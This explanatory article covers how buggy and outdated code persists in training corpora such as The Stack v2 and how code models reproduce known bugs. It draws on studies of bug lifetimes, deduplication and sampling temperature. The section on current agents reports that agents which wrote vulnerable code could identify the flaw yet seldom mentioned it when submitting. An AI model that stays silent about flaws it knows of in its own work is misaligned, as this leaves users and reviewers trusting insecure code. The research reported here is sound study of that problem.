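Simpler bugs can disappear much faster, especially if the person who wrote them notices. Jesse and colleagues cite a study by Mosolygó and colleagues of how long SStuBs lasted. In 40% of cases, the person who wrote the bug fixed it, in a median of 4 days. When someone else fixed it, the median was 136 days. The figure for the whole dataset is around 240 days, which must be a mean, since it is higher than both medians. A few very old bugs would be enough to raise it.

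Beale's kernel data show a similar pattern for bugs of all kinds. When a Linux fix is faulty or incomplete, the later repair names it in a "Fixes:" line, so the time between the two can be measured. Of the repairs made within three years to fixes from 2018 to 2023, 29% came in the first 30 days and about half in the first 90. The rate kept falling after that, and nearly as many repairs came between the first month and the sixth as between the sixth month and the end of the third year.

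Many bugs last days or weeks, and a smaller number last years. This combination makes the bugs in a snapshot especially different from the bugs people write.

### What a snapshot catches

Suppose that programmers introduce 50 bugs a year in some collection of projects and that each bug lasts exactly five years. On any given day, the live bugs are all those from the past five years, which makes 50 × 5 = 250. If lifetimes vary, the mean takes the place of the five years. In a steady state, where bugs come and go at constant rates,

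live bugs = bugs introduced per year × mean lifetime in years.

Now suppose the same programmers also introduce 1,000 bugs a year that last only 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

| Kind of bug | Introduced per year | Mean lifetime | Live on any day | Share of bugs introduced | Share of live bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 1,000 | 0.1 years | 100 | 95% | 29% |
| Long-lived | 50 | 5 years | 250 | 5% | 71% |

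These programmers make 20 short-lived errors for every long-lived one, but a snapshot of their code contains five long-lived errors for every two short-lived ones. If a model trained on that snapshot reproduced its error rates perfectly, the model's mix of errors would be very different from the programmers', and a researcher who compared its output with commit records would wrongly conclude that it hadn't matched its training data.

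We can do a rough version of this calculation with real data, using the SStuB figures. Authors fixed 40% of the bugs themselves. If we treat 4 days as the mean lifetime of those bugs and 136 days as the mean for the rest, the self-fixed bugs would make up only 2% of the live bugs in a snapshot. The true means are certainly longer, so the 2% is only a rough indication.

For vulnerabilities we can go further, because Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. In such a distribution the chance of a fix doesn't depend on age. With a mean of 1,501 days, a vulnerability has about a 22% chance of a fix within the next year, whether it is new or already ten years old. (This describes the vulnerabilities that people did eventually find, so it says nothing about how likely they are to find the rest.)

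If μ is the mean lifetime, the share of introduced vulnerabilities that last longer than t is e^(−t/μ). A vulnerability's chance of being in a snapshot is proportional to its lifetime, so the share of vulnerabilities in a snapshot that last longer than t is (1 + t/μ)e^(−t/μ). Vulnerabilities fixed within a year make up 22% of those introduced but only 2.5% of those in a snapshot. Those that last longer than the mean of 4.1 years make up 37% of those introduced and 74% of those in a snapshot. Vulnerabilities in a snapshot last 2μ on average, or more than eight years, from introduction to fix.

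All this assumes a steady state, and real code isn't quite in one. GitHub found support for part of the assumption when it ran CodeQL, its tool for finding suspicious code without running it, on every commit to several thousand popular projects over five years. A line written in 2020 was about as likely to introduce a possible vulnerability as one written in 2016. But the amount of code keeps growing, and so have bug lifetimes. Alexopoulos and colleagues grouped bugs by the year they were fixed and found that the average lifetime rose by about 43 days per year. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) reports an 85% increase in average lifespans between 2017 and 2024, based on 31,267 vulnerability reports in ten programming languages. Part of such a rise is unavoidable, because a bug can't be older than its project, so the maximum possible lifetime increases as projects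 age.

Young projects contain fewer old bugs for the same reason. After three years, the projects in the example would have 150 long-lived bugs instead of 250, and 40% of all their bugs would be short-lived. The extreme case is a finished program that somebody uploads in a single commit and never changes. Nobody fixes its bugs after that, so every snapshot contains both kinds in the proportions in which the programmer left them. A training set with many abandoned repositories should therefore be closer to the human error rate than the formula suggests. The lifetime studies don't help much here because they depend on projects where people report and fix vulnerabilities.

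No corpus shows the full human error rate, because programmers correct many mistakes before they commit, and the commit history doesn't record those mistakes.

### What a history corpus repeats

A corpus of past versions repeats a bug for as long as the bug survives, as with the 30-version file described earlier. In *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) ran CodeQL on successive releases of three open-source driving systems. The weaknesses it flagged often persisted for more than six months and through several releases.

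How much this changes the mix depends on how often people edit the files. Suppose each file in the example gets ten unrelated edits a year. A bug that lasts 0.1 years appears in the version that introduced it and, on average, in one more. A bug that lasts five years appears in 51 versions. Each year's 1,000 short-lived bugs then produce 2,000 buggy file versions, and the 50 long-lived bugs produce 2,550. Short-lived bugs account for 44% of the buggy versions in the complete history, compared with 29% in a snapshot, because the complete history includes every bug at least once.

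Training on every version of a file doesn't necessarily make the training data buggier overall, because the file's correct code repeats too. But a single mistake can appear dozens of times, often with nearly identical code around it, which gives the model more opportunity to memorize it.

In the format that *Seed-Coder* describes, the model predicts the changes in each commit. It has to predict each bug only once, in the commit that introduced it, so short-lived bugs again make up 95% of the errors it learns to write. Long-lived bugs can still appear many times in the surrounding code that the model gets as context. With the same programmers and the same mistakes, short-lived bugs are 29%, 44% or 95% of the total, depending only on how the model's developers turned the repositories into training text. Any test of whether a model matches the error rate in its data has to measure that rate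 in the actual training text.

### Bugs nobody has found yet

Every lifetime study of this kind includes only bugs that have been found, so the bugs that last longest are the most likely to be missing. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods from medicine, partly corrects for this by counting a known bug with no fix as having lasted at least until the end of the study, but it still leaves out bugs that nobody has found. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies survival analysis to long-term support versions of Linux and finds a median time to a fix of 1,976 days, or 5.4 years.

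Studies that rely on CVEs miss many short-lived bugs, which biases the average lifetime in the other direction and makes it look longer. Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that syzkaller, the program behind syzbot, had led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux, most of which never got a CVE. This is partly because developers often fix such bugs before the next release.

The undiscovered bugs are likely to matter more for training data. Suppose the programmers in the example also introduce 20 bugs a year that nobody finds for 30 years. These would be only 2% of the bugs they write, but once the projects are 30 years old, every snapshot would contain 600 of them, more than all the other live bugs combined.

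The Linux kernel gives an idea of how large this hidden group can be. Beale found that as AI tools for finding bugs came into wide use in 2026, the number of vulnerability fixes jumped from about 3,000 a year to 8,283 in eleven months. The median age of the fixed bugs rose to 4.9 years, and the share more than ten years old rose from about 16% to 25%. That works out to roughly 2,000 of these older bugs, compared with about 500 a year before. These figures cover all kernel fixes with a CVE, so they include bugs that people found without AI.

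To check that this wasn't just because there was more old code, Beale compared the number of fixes with the number expected from the code's age, based on 2018 to 2025. From July to September 2026, code more than six months old received 3.9 times as many fixes as expected. Adjusting for more complete record-keeping reduces the increase to about threefold. Most of these bugs had been in one of the most heavily tested programs in the world for years, and the earlier lifetime figures did not account for them.

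The Stack v2 uses an archive copy from September 2023. More than half of the kernel vulnerabilities fixed in 2026 were at least 4.9 years old, so they must already have been in the kernel by then. If those ages hold for all 8,283 fixes, a copy of the kernel from that month contained over 4,000 vulnerabilities that developers would fix in 2026 alone. Nobody building a training set in 2023 could have identified them from the commit history, because the fixes didn't exist yet. Counts of known-buggy code in training data are therefore minimums, and they will rise as people and AI tools find more old bugs.

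## How much training code has already been fixed elsewhere?

About 3% of the files in The Stack v2 have a newer version created in a commit that looks like a bug fix. The figures behind this estimate come from *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025), which traces the dataset's files through the history of nearly all public code. The dataset takes only the latest commit from each repository, but it still contains outdated files, mainly because programmers copy files between projects and a fix to the original doesn't reach the copies.

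### Looking up 583 million files

The Stack v2 gives the git hash of every file version it contains. World of Code, a research archive with more than 26 billion file versions, records which commits created each version and which commits replaced it. Identical files have the same hash everywhere, so Jahanshahi and Mockus could look up each file by its hash and find fixes made in any project, including projects outside The Stack v2. They counted a file version as buggy if any project had replaced it in a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix", "bug", "issue", "error" or "problem".

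They examined two editions of the dataset. The smaller one covers 17 programming languages and has had more duplicates and low-quality files removed.

| | Full edition | Smaller edition |
|---|---|---|
| File versions | 583 million | 87 million |
| Never changed after creation | 58% | 53% |
| Have a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those replaced in a likely fix | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Share of all files replaced in a likely fix | 3.0% | 1.5% |

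The last row is the product of the two above it (0.173 × 0.173 ≈ 0.030 and 0.102 × 0.144 ≈ 0.015). The two 17.3% figures match by coincidence. That is about 17 million files in the full edition and 1.3 million in the smaller one. Deduplication may not explain the whole difference, because only 26% of the smaller edition's files also appear in the full one.

The multiplication is a little rough because the first percentage comes from a random sample of files and the second from a random sample of commits, which is more likely to include files that many projects have changed. We can check the method for known vulnerabilities, because Jahanshahi and Mockus searched the entire smaller edition for them. Their sample percentages imply that about 24,000 of its files have a newer version from a commit that mentions a CVE number. The full search found 19,944 such files, or about 1 in 4,400, and the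 commits mentioned 6,947 different CVEs.

Most of these fixes were made well before the cutoff. The median date of the commits that replaced files was June 2020, more than three years before the September 2023 archive copy that The Stack v2 uses.

More than half of the files have no later version anywhere, so they can't have a fix on record, which is partly why the 3% is low. Among the files that somebody did change, about one in six had a likely fix. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that the unchanged files are of lower quality, since the first version of a program that people use is rarely free of errors, but they have no direct evidence for this.

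### What the 3% gets wrong

Some commits counted as fixes don't fix bugs. Commits called "Add error page" or "Correct spelling in README" would both be counted, for example. When Jahanshahi and Mockus read 20 randomly chosen commits, three were not clearly bug fixes. Removing that 15% would lower the estimate from 3.0% to about 2.5%, but with a sample of 20, the true share of commits wrongly counted as fixes could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

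Even when a commit does fix a bug, some of the files it changes may be wrongly labeled as buggy. If a programmer fixes one bug in a commit that changes ten files, all ten old versions count as buggy. In a manual check that Herbold and colleagues cite, about 64% of such file changes had nothing to do with the bug. If the same share applies here, only about 1% of the files in The Stack v2 would contain a bug that one of these commits fixed. Even for those files, the label doesn't identify the faulty line, and the rest of the file may be fine, so the 3% figure can't be used as an error rate for lines or functions.

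Other errors make the count too low. The method checks only the next version of each file. Suppose another shop had copied `shipping.py` in March and never updated it. The next version, in June, added express delivery, and the delivery bug wasn't fixed until the version after that, in November. The March copy would count as having a newer version but not as fixed, although it contains the bug. The keyword search also misses fixes with uninformative commit messages, and the CVE search misses fixes committed before the vulnerability was disclosed. Neither search can find bugs that were discovered after the archive was copied.

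These errors don't necessarily cancel out, so it's safer to read the estimate as "a few percent, perhaps less" than as exactly 3%.

### How old versions get into a snapshot

Programmers usually reuse a library by listing its name and version in a file, and a package manager downloads it. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot can then warn them when that version has a known vulnerability. But programmers can also copy the library's files into their own repository, which is called vendoring. After that, nothing connects the copy to the original, so when the original is fixed, somebody has to notice and copy the fix over.

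Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022), in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, coined the term "orphan vulnerability" for a flaw that remains in copied code after another project has found and fixed it. They used World of Code to find every project that had ever contained a vulnerable version of certain files, then checked which version each project had in 2021.

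| Vulnerability | Fixed in the original | Projects still with a vulnerable version | Projects that had moved to a known fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-12652 in libpng, an image library | August 2017 | 63,441 | 458 |
| CVE-2021-3449 in OpenSSL | March 2021 | 1,614 | 11 |
| Heartbleed in OpenSSL | April 2014 | 121 | 3,156 |

The table omits projects that had deleted the file or changed it in some other way. Heartbleed was front-page news, and nearly all of the 121 projects that still had it were abandoned. The libpng flaw had also been public for years, but far fewer people had heard of it.

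The libpng count includes forks (copies of a whole repository that keep its history) and many dormant projects, so it is less alarming than it looks. After removing these and any other duplicates, Reid and colleagues had 1,457 active projects left. They checked 88, found that 82 still had the flaw, and sent each of those a patch. Within about two weeks, seven projects had accepted the patch and one had switched to a newer libpng. Two decided to keep the vulnerable code, and the other 72 didn't reply. Dependabot hadn't warned any of these projects that were on GitHub about the flaw.

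Later work suggests that these cases are fairly typical. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined a random 0.1% of the commits in World of Code and found 690,500 cases in which a file's exact contents had already appeared in another project. About 29% of these were probably generated files or coincidences. The typical copied file was 155 days old when someone copied it, and only 4.3% of the commits recorded where the file came from. A separate search for vulnerable code found 17,314 commits that had copied a file version with a CVE, and 88% of them were vendoring a library. The project later adopted the exact fixed version in 47% of cases. In 84%, somebody at least changed the vulnerable file, although that change may not have fixed the flaw. The median change to the copy came 640 days after the original fix.

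Forks spread old code in the same way. PANDA, a tool for analyzing programs as they run, began as a fork of the machine emulator QEMU and has rarely taken in QEMU's later commits, so it still had a vulnerability from 2019 that QEMU had fixed. In *Did You Forkget It?*, Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) searched the Software Heritage archive for such cases. They flagged any commit whose history included the commit that introduced a vulnerability but not the one that fixed it. Starting from 7,162 repositories with known vulnerabilities, they found 2.2 million forks that might be affected. They checked 195 pairs of a popular fork and a serious vulnerability by hand and confirmed the flaw in 135. The method would still flag a fork that had made the same repair in a commit of its own.

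Copying also makes the fixes harder to find. In the full edition of The Stack v2, 15% of the files appear in more than one project. For about two thirds of those files, the dataset names a project other than the one where the file first appeared. Anyone who checked only the named project's history could miss a fix made in the original project.

### Which copy survives deduplication

Dataset builders remove exact duplicates, so the 63,441 copies of libpng yield fewer training examples. But Reid and colleagues found 951 older versions of the vulnerable libpng file, each with different contents. Removing most of those requires near-deduplication, which groups files that overlap heavily and keeps one from each group.

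The usual method breaks each file into overlapping runs of five tokens. If A and B are the sets of runs from two files, their similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs they share divided by the number in either. In practice, programs estimate J from a short fingerprint of each file. The Stack v2 and v3 both group files with a similarity of at least 0.7.

A bug fix usually changes far too little of a file for deduplication to treat the two versions as different. A file of 1,000 tokens has 996 five-token runs, and changing one token affects at most five of them. If no runs repeat within a version, the two versions share at least 991 of at most 1,001 distinct runs, so J is about 0.99. The buggy and repaired versions end up in the same group, and the model trains on whichever one is kept under the selection rule.

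Neither The Stack v2 nor v3 puts the newest file first. According to Chopra, The Stack v2 chose files by license, then by stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), then by number of forks, and used the date only to break remaining ties. Hugging Face chose the training files for The Stack v3 by stars, forks, license and the earliest creation date of the repository, so the file's age didn't matter. Favoring popular projects may help if the most popular one is the original and its developers maintain it, but popular projects can have flaws too. After Reid and colleagues merged related forks, the 1,614 projects with the OpenSSL flaw came down to 132, and four of those had more than 10,000 stars.

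The 3% figure may not apply to The Stack v3, which Jahanshahi and Mockus didn't examine. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* (2026), a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the new crawl skipped forks with fewer than five stars, which should keep out many stale copies. The new version also fixed an error that had made The Stack v2's deduplication discard more files than intended.

### Deduplicating a whole history

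Choosing which copy to keep matters even more in a history corpus, where most of a group may be versions of the same file. Chopra found that a typical full history holds 19 times as much text as the current code in the random sample of 306 repositories, and 89 times as much in 25 mature repositories. Most of this text is repeated, because a commit usually changes only a few lines of a file. In the random sample, only 8.7% of the text in changed files was new, compared with 1.9% in the mature repositories.

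Removing exact duplicates barely helps, since every version differs from the others by at least a few characters. Near-deduplication reduced the text to about twice the size of the current code in both groups, but it often kept an old version. The script that Chopra tested, a public one from the developers of The Stack v2, keeps whichever file in a group it reads first. With the files sorted by hash, which is effectively random with respect to time, it kept the current version of 52% of files in the random sample and 40% in the mature repositories. Putting the newest versions first raised both figures to 94% and added very little text. (The mature figures for deduplication come from only 10 of the 25 repositories, because the longest histories took too long to process.)

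If the three versions of `shipping.py` were similar enough to form one group, a random choice would keep the delivery bug two times out of three. Putting the newest version first would keep the fix. The newest version of a file can contain a new bug, but it also has all the earlier repairs that programmers haven't undone.

Chopra knows of no published dataset whose developers ran near-deduplication across the versions of a file, so these percentages describe what would happen if a developer did so with the standard script. They also don't show how often the surviving old version lacks a bug fix rather than some other change. Neither Chopra nor Jahanshahi and Mockus trained a model, so their measurements can't show whether training on the outdated files makes a model's code worse.

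Training data that isn't deduplicated across versions of a file can contain many copies of a fix, just as it can of a bug. Chopra tracked 2,229 fixes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks models to solve real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. A later version of a file counted as containing the fix if it had at least 90% of the substantive lines the fix added. The median fix appeared in 18 later versions on the project's main branch, and 88% appeared in at least two. Deleting the repaired file from the training data would remove only one of these copies, and near-deduplication that keeps the newest version would usually keep the fix too. A model may therefore write the correct line because that exact repair appeared many times in its training data, which makes it harder to test whether the model has learned to avoid the mistake.

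## What does next-token training do with a common mistake?

Training data often contains many copies of both a mistake and its correction. Which one a model writes depends on how often each follows similar code in the data, and on the sampling settings used to choose among the likely next tokens. The usual settings make occasional mistakes rarer than they are in the data, but they make a mistake more frequent if it is the most common way of writing something.

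### Matching the data

Suppose that 30% of programmers who write the free-delivery rule type `>` and 70% type `>=`, all after the same preceding code. If a model gives `>` the probability p and `>=` the rest, its average loss at that point is

−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p).

This is smallest at p = 0.3, so training moves the model toward predicting the mistake as often as people make it. If the software then picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, 30% of the completions will contain the bug. A model that fitted its data perfectly would reproduce every error this way, as often as it appears in each context.

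The context is all the text that comes before the predicted token, so the same mistake can have many different rates in one model. For example, a comment saying "free from 50 euros" should make `>` less likely. Real contexts rarely repeat exactly, so the model has to estimate the frequencies from similar code, and no model does this perfectly.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models come close to matching the frequencies in their training data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) took models that had been pretrained but not trained further, and tested them on questions with known answers. When they answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated, meaning that answers to which they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Even models with under a billion parameters did well. We would expect this from a model that matches frequencies, but these were not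 coding tasks, and the test compared the probabilities with how often the answers were correct, not with error rates in the training data. Reasoning before answering could spoil the calibration, as could later training.

### Three cases at different temperatures

Most software doesn't sample from the model's probabilities as they stand. It first adjusts them with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

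P_T(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / Σ P(y)^(1/T).

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains that a temperature (T) of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values favor the most likely tokens. As T approaches 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

At T = 0.5, the adjustment squares each probability. If 30% of continuations are wrong and 70% share one correct form, the chance of an error becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%. The table gives the error rate for this and two other cases.

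| Continuations in the data | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% wrong, 70% in one correct form | 30% | 15.5% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 60% wrong, 40% in one correct form | 60% | 69% | 88% | 100% |
| 30% wrong in one form, 70% split equally over five correct forms | 30% | 48% | 90% | 100% |

The last row is the least intuitive, because the model makes a mistake that most programmers avoided. Suppose 30% of them protect stored passwords with `md5`, an outdated function that is easy to attack, and the rest are split equally among five safe functions with different names. Each safe function has only 14%, so `md5` is the most likely single choice and greedy decoding picks it every time. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in multiple-choice questions, where "computer" and "PC" compete for probability although they mean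 the same thing.

The effect of temperature also depends on where the correct forms diverge, because temperature acts on one token at a time. If all five safe functions belonged to a module called `secure`, the first choice would be between `secure` at 70% and `md5` at 30%. At T = 0.5 the error rate would then be 15.5%, however many functions the module contained. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves more generally that lowering the temperature isn't the same as favoring the most likely complete sequences. So the table applies to a single choice, and longer code involves many.

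Lower temperatures therefore remove scattered errors and make shared ones more frequent. An error is shared in this sense if it is the most likely continuation at that point, even if it is rare across the code as a whole.

### Outperforming the people in the data

Removing scattered errors can make a model better than anyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved when this can happen and tested it with chess. In their simplest setting, every expert is equally likely to supply the answer to any question. A perfectly fitted model then gives each answer its average probability across the experts. At a temperature of 1, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. Lowering the temperature acts like a majority vote, and a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always choosing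 the most likely answer does. For example, this works with a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random.

The chess test used models with 50 million parameters, trained on Lichess games by players below a maximum rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of roughly 1500. The improvement came largely from a few positions. Compared with a temperature of 1, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, sampling at a low temperature acts as a vote among them and removes the blunders.

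The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied, and they measured less variety in that dataset. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors, and voting can't help when all the players misunderstand a position.

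They didn't test programming, where people may share more mistakes because they copy code and follow the same tutorials. Majority voting is also only one way to surpass the experts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it "skill denoising" and distinguish it from "skill selection" and "skill generalization", which they study with simulated experts who know different things.

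### Do bugs look improbable?

Low temperatures help with real bugs only if the buggy version is usually less likely than the correct one. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, examined 8,296 bug-fixing commits in ten Java projects. Their language model, much simpler than today's, predicted each token by counting what had followed the same short sequence elsewhere in the project and in the current file. They measured how surprising a line was by its entropy, the average of −log₂ P(token) over the line. One extra bit means a typical token was half as likely.

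When a fix deleted no more than two lines from a file, the deleted lines had about 1.7 bits more entropy than lines that hadn't needed fixing, so a typical token was roughly 30% as likely. The difference fell to about 0.8 bits across fixes that deleted up to 30 lines, perhaps because the larger commits included unrelated changes. Repairs lowered the code's entropy by about 1.6 bits for the smallest fixes and 0.55 bits across all of them. In the networking library Netty, for instance, a programmer had called `setSuccess`, although the same file used `trySuccess` three times elsewhere. Correcting the call cut the line's entropy from 5.96 to 1.34 bits.

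This suggests that many bugs are the scattered kind, but there were clear exceptions. In one, a programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The copied line looked ordinary, and the fix raised its entropy by 5.75 bits. Correct code can also be surprising because it is new to the project. For someone checking only 5% of the code, ranking lines by entropy alone was just 17% better than random order. It was more than twice as good as random order once Ray and colleagues adjusted for the type of statement. Their sample also includes only bugs that somebody had fixed, so it may overrepresent lines that look odd and are easier to notice.

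Results for later models are more mixed. Jesse and colleagues found that Codex gave similar probabilities to completions matching a known SStuB and those matching its fix. But they measured only completions that Codex had written itself, which would tend to be likely in either case, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the least likely token in the buggy version with the least likely token in the fixed one and found that the fixed code scored better, even though the models wrote the bug more often. A score for a whole snippet doesn't show which version the model would start writing, since that depends on which token it chooses where the two versions diverge.

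### Buggy code in the prompt

Earlier mistakes in a file can lead a model to make an error it would otherwise avoid. Suppose that 60% of programmers are careful and make a certain mistake 10% of the time, while the other 40% are careless and make it 60% of the time. Overall, 30% of the continuations are wrong, so greedy decoding avoids the mistake. Now suppose the file already contains three mistakes of this kind. If each programmer's mistakes are independent of one another, the author is almost certainly careless, and the chance of another mistake is about 60%. Greedy decoding now makes the mistake every time. After three correct examples instead, the chance would be only 13%. A model that predicts its data well should therefore write worse code after bad code, even if it could write better.

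Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested this with Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They wrote solutions containing a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error, for 30 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises with tests. They gave Codex 158 HumanEval problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either all correct or all subtly buggy. At a sampling temperature of 0.2, Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples. Adding an instruction to write correct code "even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little. Codex also did better after correct examples than after none.

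The gap between the two kinds of prompt grew with model size. As *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out, larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. A model that solves almost no problems also can't do much worse, so some of the growth in the gap may reflect greater ability. Chen and colleagues considered whether the models did worse because the prompts were unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of code with such bugs.

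In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put the bug inside the unfinished program. They took correct HumanEval solutions, reversed one operator (changing `+` to `−`, for example), kept the versions that then failed a test, and cut them off after the change, which gave them 1,896 partial programs. They built a second set from programming contests, pairing a user's rejected submission with that user's later accepted one. The table gives the share of CodeGen-2B's single attempts that passed every test. CodeGen-2B was the best of the four models in their main comparison.

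| What the model had to continue | HumanEval | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct partial code | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| Partial code with a potential bug | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| No partial code | 9.3% | 8.6% |

The model did worse with a buggy start than with no start, but this doesn't mean it imitated the bug. Because the bug was already in the program, the usual correct continuation would fail, so the model had to detect the bug and work around it. In 90% of the HumanEval cases, it continued much as it would have without the bug. Having another model rewrite the most suspicious line first raised the HumanEval score on buggy partial code from 3.1% to 24.9%, but lowered the score on correct partial code from 54.9% to 49.6%. The method found suspicious lines by looking for tokens much less likely than the model's top choice, so it depends on the model assigning bugs a low probability.

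A bug in code that never runs avoids this difficulty. *Comment Traps* (2025) placed commented-out defective code just above the point where two programming assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, had to continue. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites this study among the evidence that models reproduce defects from their context and that telling them to ignore the defects only partly helps.

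### Current agents follow bad examples too

Sun and colleagues also tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They chose 20 sites of past memory-safety vulnerabilities in five real C and C++ projects, removed the code there, and asked an agent to write it again from a description. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure or insecure. An attempt counted as secure if the project built and an input known to trigger the old vulnerability no longer crashed it.

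All five models wrote secure code less often when the surrounding code was insecure. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the most, from 91% secure to 42%. The test used places where the models had closely similar code to follow, so the average drop in ordinary work is probably smaller. In a separate test, three of the models built 96 small web applications next to other, unrelated ones. Insecure neighbors lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 points compared with no neighbors, and secure neighbors raised it by 4.4.

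The type of vulnerability mattered. Neighbors with weaknesses that couldn't occur in the new application had only small and inconsistent effects. If the agents were continuing in the style of a careless programmer, as in the calculation above, any kind of bad code should have made their code worse. A better explanation is that they were following a particular example. The older Codex result looks more like the careless-programmer effect, since its buggy examples came from different problems.

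Warnings narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the project's style, the gap in the C and C++ tasks widened to between 39 and 55 points. Telling them to be careful with existing code, or to follow good security practice, reduced it to between 11 and 32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time when the surrounding code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it wasn't.

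The agents usually had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review vulnerable code they had just written, and the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar vulnerable code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. But GPT-6 Astra never mentioned the flaw when it submitted its code, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 11.8% of its vulnerable code.

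## Where a person once wrote a bug, does the model write it too?

Models often repeat the bug a person wrote. Researchers have cut off old programs just before a known bug and had a model continue them. Depending on the model and the test, it wrote the exact bug in about 3% to 28% of cases. In one of the three main experiments, it wrote the bug up to twice as often as the known fix, and in the other two the rates were close. But the researchers counted bugs only at places where a programmer had already made a mistake, so we can't tell from their results how often models make mistakes in ordinary code, or whether a second programmer would have done better.

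### Three completion experiments

Jesse and colleagues started with all 63,923 SStuBs. They dropped every bug whose fix also changed other code, because those changes, such as a new variable higher up in the file, could reveal which version the model was continuing. After they removed duplicates, 16,899 bugs were left. Each model wrote 64 tokens, more than enough for the median SStuB, which is 25 tokens long. A completion counted as the bug or the fix only if it contained the whole statement, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Davinci, the larger of two Codex models, wrote the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times.

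Among the open models, the ratio of bugs to fixes fell with size, from 1.94 for the smallest CodeGen model to 1.30 for the largest, which has 16 billion parameters. The largest model repeated more bugs than the smallest (4,299 compared with 3,709), but the number of fixes it wrote rose much faster, from 1,911 to 3,296. Larger models were better at predicting both the buggy and the fixed versions.

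Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, ran a smaller test on 153 vulnerabilities in C and C++. They deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, then accepted Copilot's first suggestion. It matched the vulnerable code exactly in 35 cases and the fix in 31. Three graduate students then compared the other 87 suggestions with both versions, without knowing which was which. At least two of the three matched 16 more suggestions to the vulnerable code and 8 more to the fix, bringing the totals to 51 vulnerable (33%), 39 fixed (25%) and 63 neither. If Copilot were equally likely to write either version, a gap at least this large between vulnerable and fixed would still occur about one time in four.

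In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that researchers often use to test debugging tools. They gave each model the code before each buggy line and judged only the first line it wrote. They later added DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers.

The three groups scored near-matches differently, so the table counts only exact ones.

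| Model | Experiment | Known bug | Known fix | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Davinci | Jesse and colleagues | 26% | 13% | 60% |
| CodeGen 16B | Jesse and colleagues | 25% | 20% | 55% |
| Copilot | Asare and colleagues | 23% | 20% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Guo and colleagues | 28% | 28% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | Guo and colleagues | 17% | 23% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Guo and colleagues | 12% | 14% | 74% |
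| StarCoder2-15B | Guo and colleagues | 5% | 6% | 89% |

Guo and colleagues give two figures for GPT-4o's identical bugs, 27.84% and 82.61%. Both describe the same 152 completions, first as a share of all 546 completions and then as a share of the 184 classed as buggy (the other 32 only resembled the old bug). At one point, they mistakenly describe 27.84% as a share of the bugs. They also report in the abstract that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to historical ones, but this doesn't follow from their results table. The average of the seven models' percentages is 36.7%, and pooling all their buggy completions gives 39.8%.

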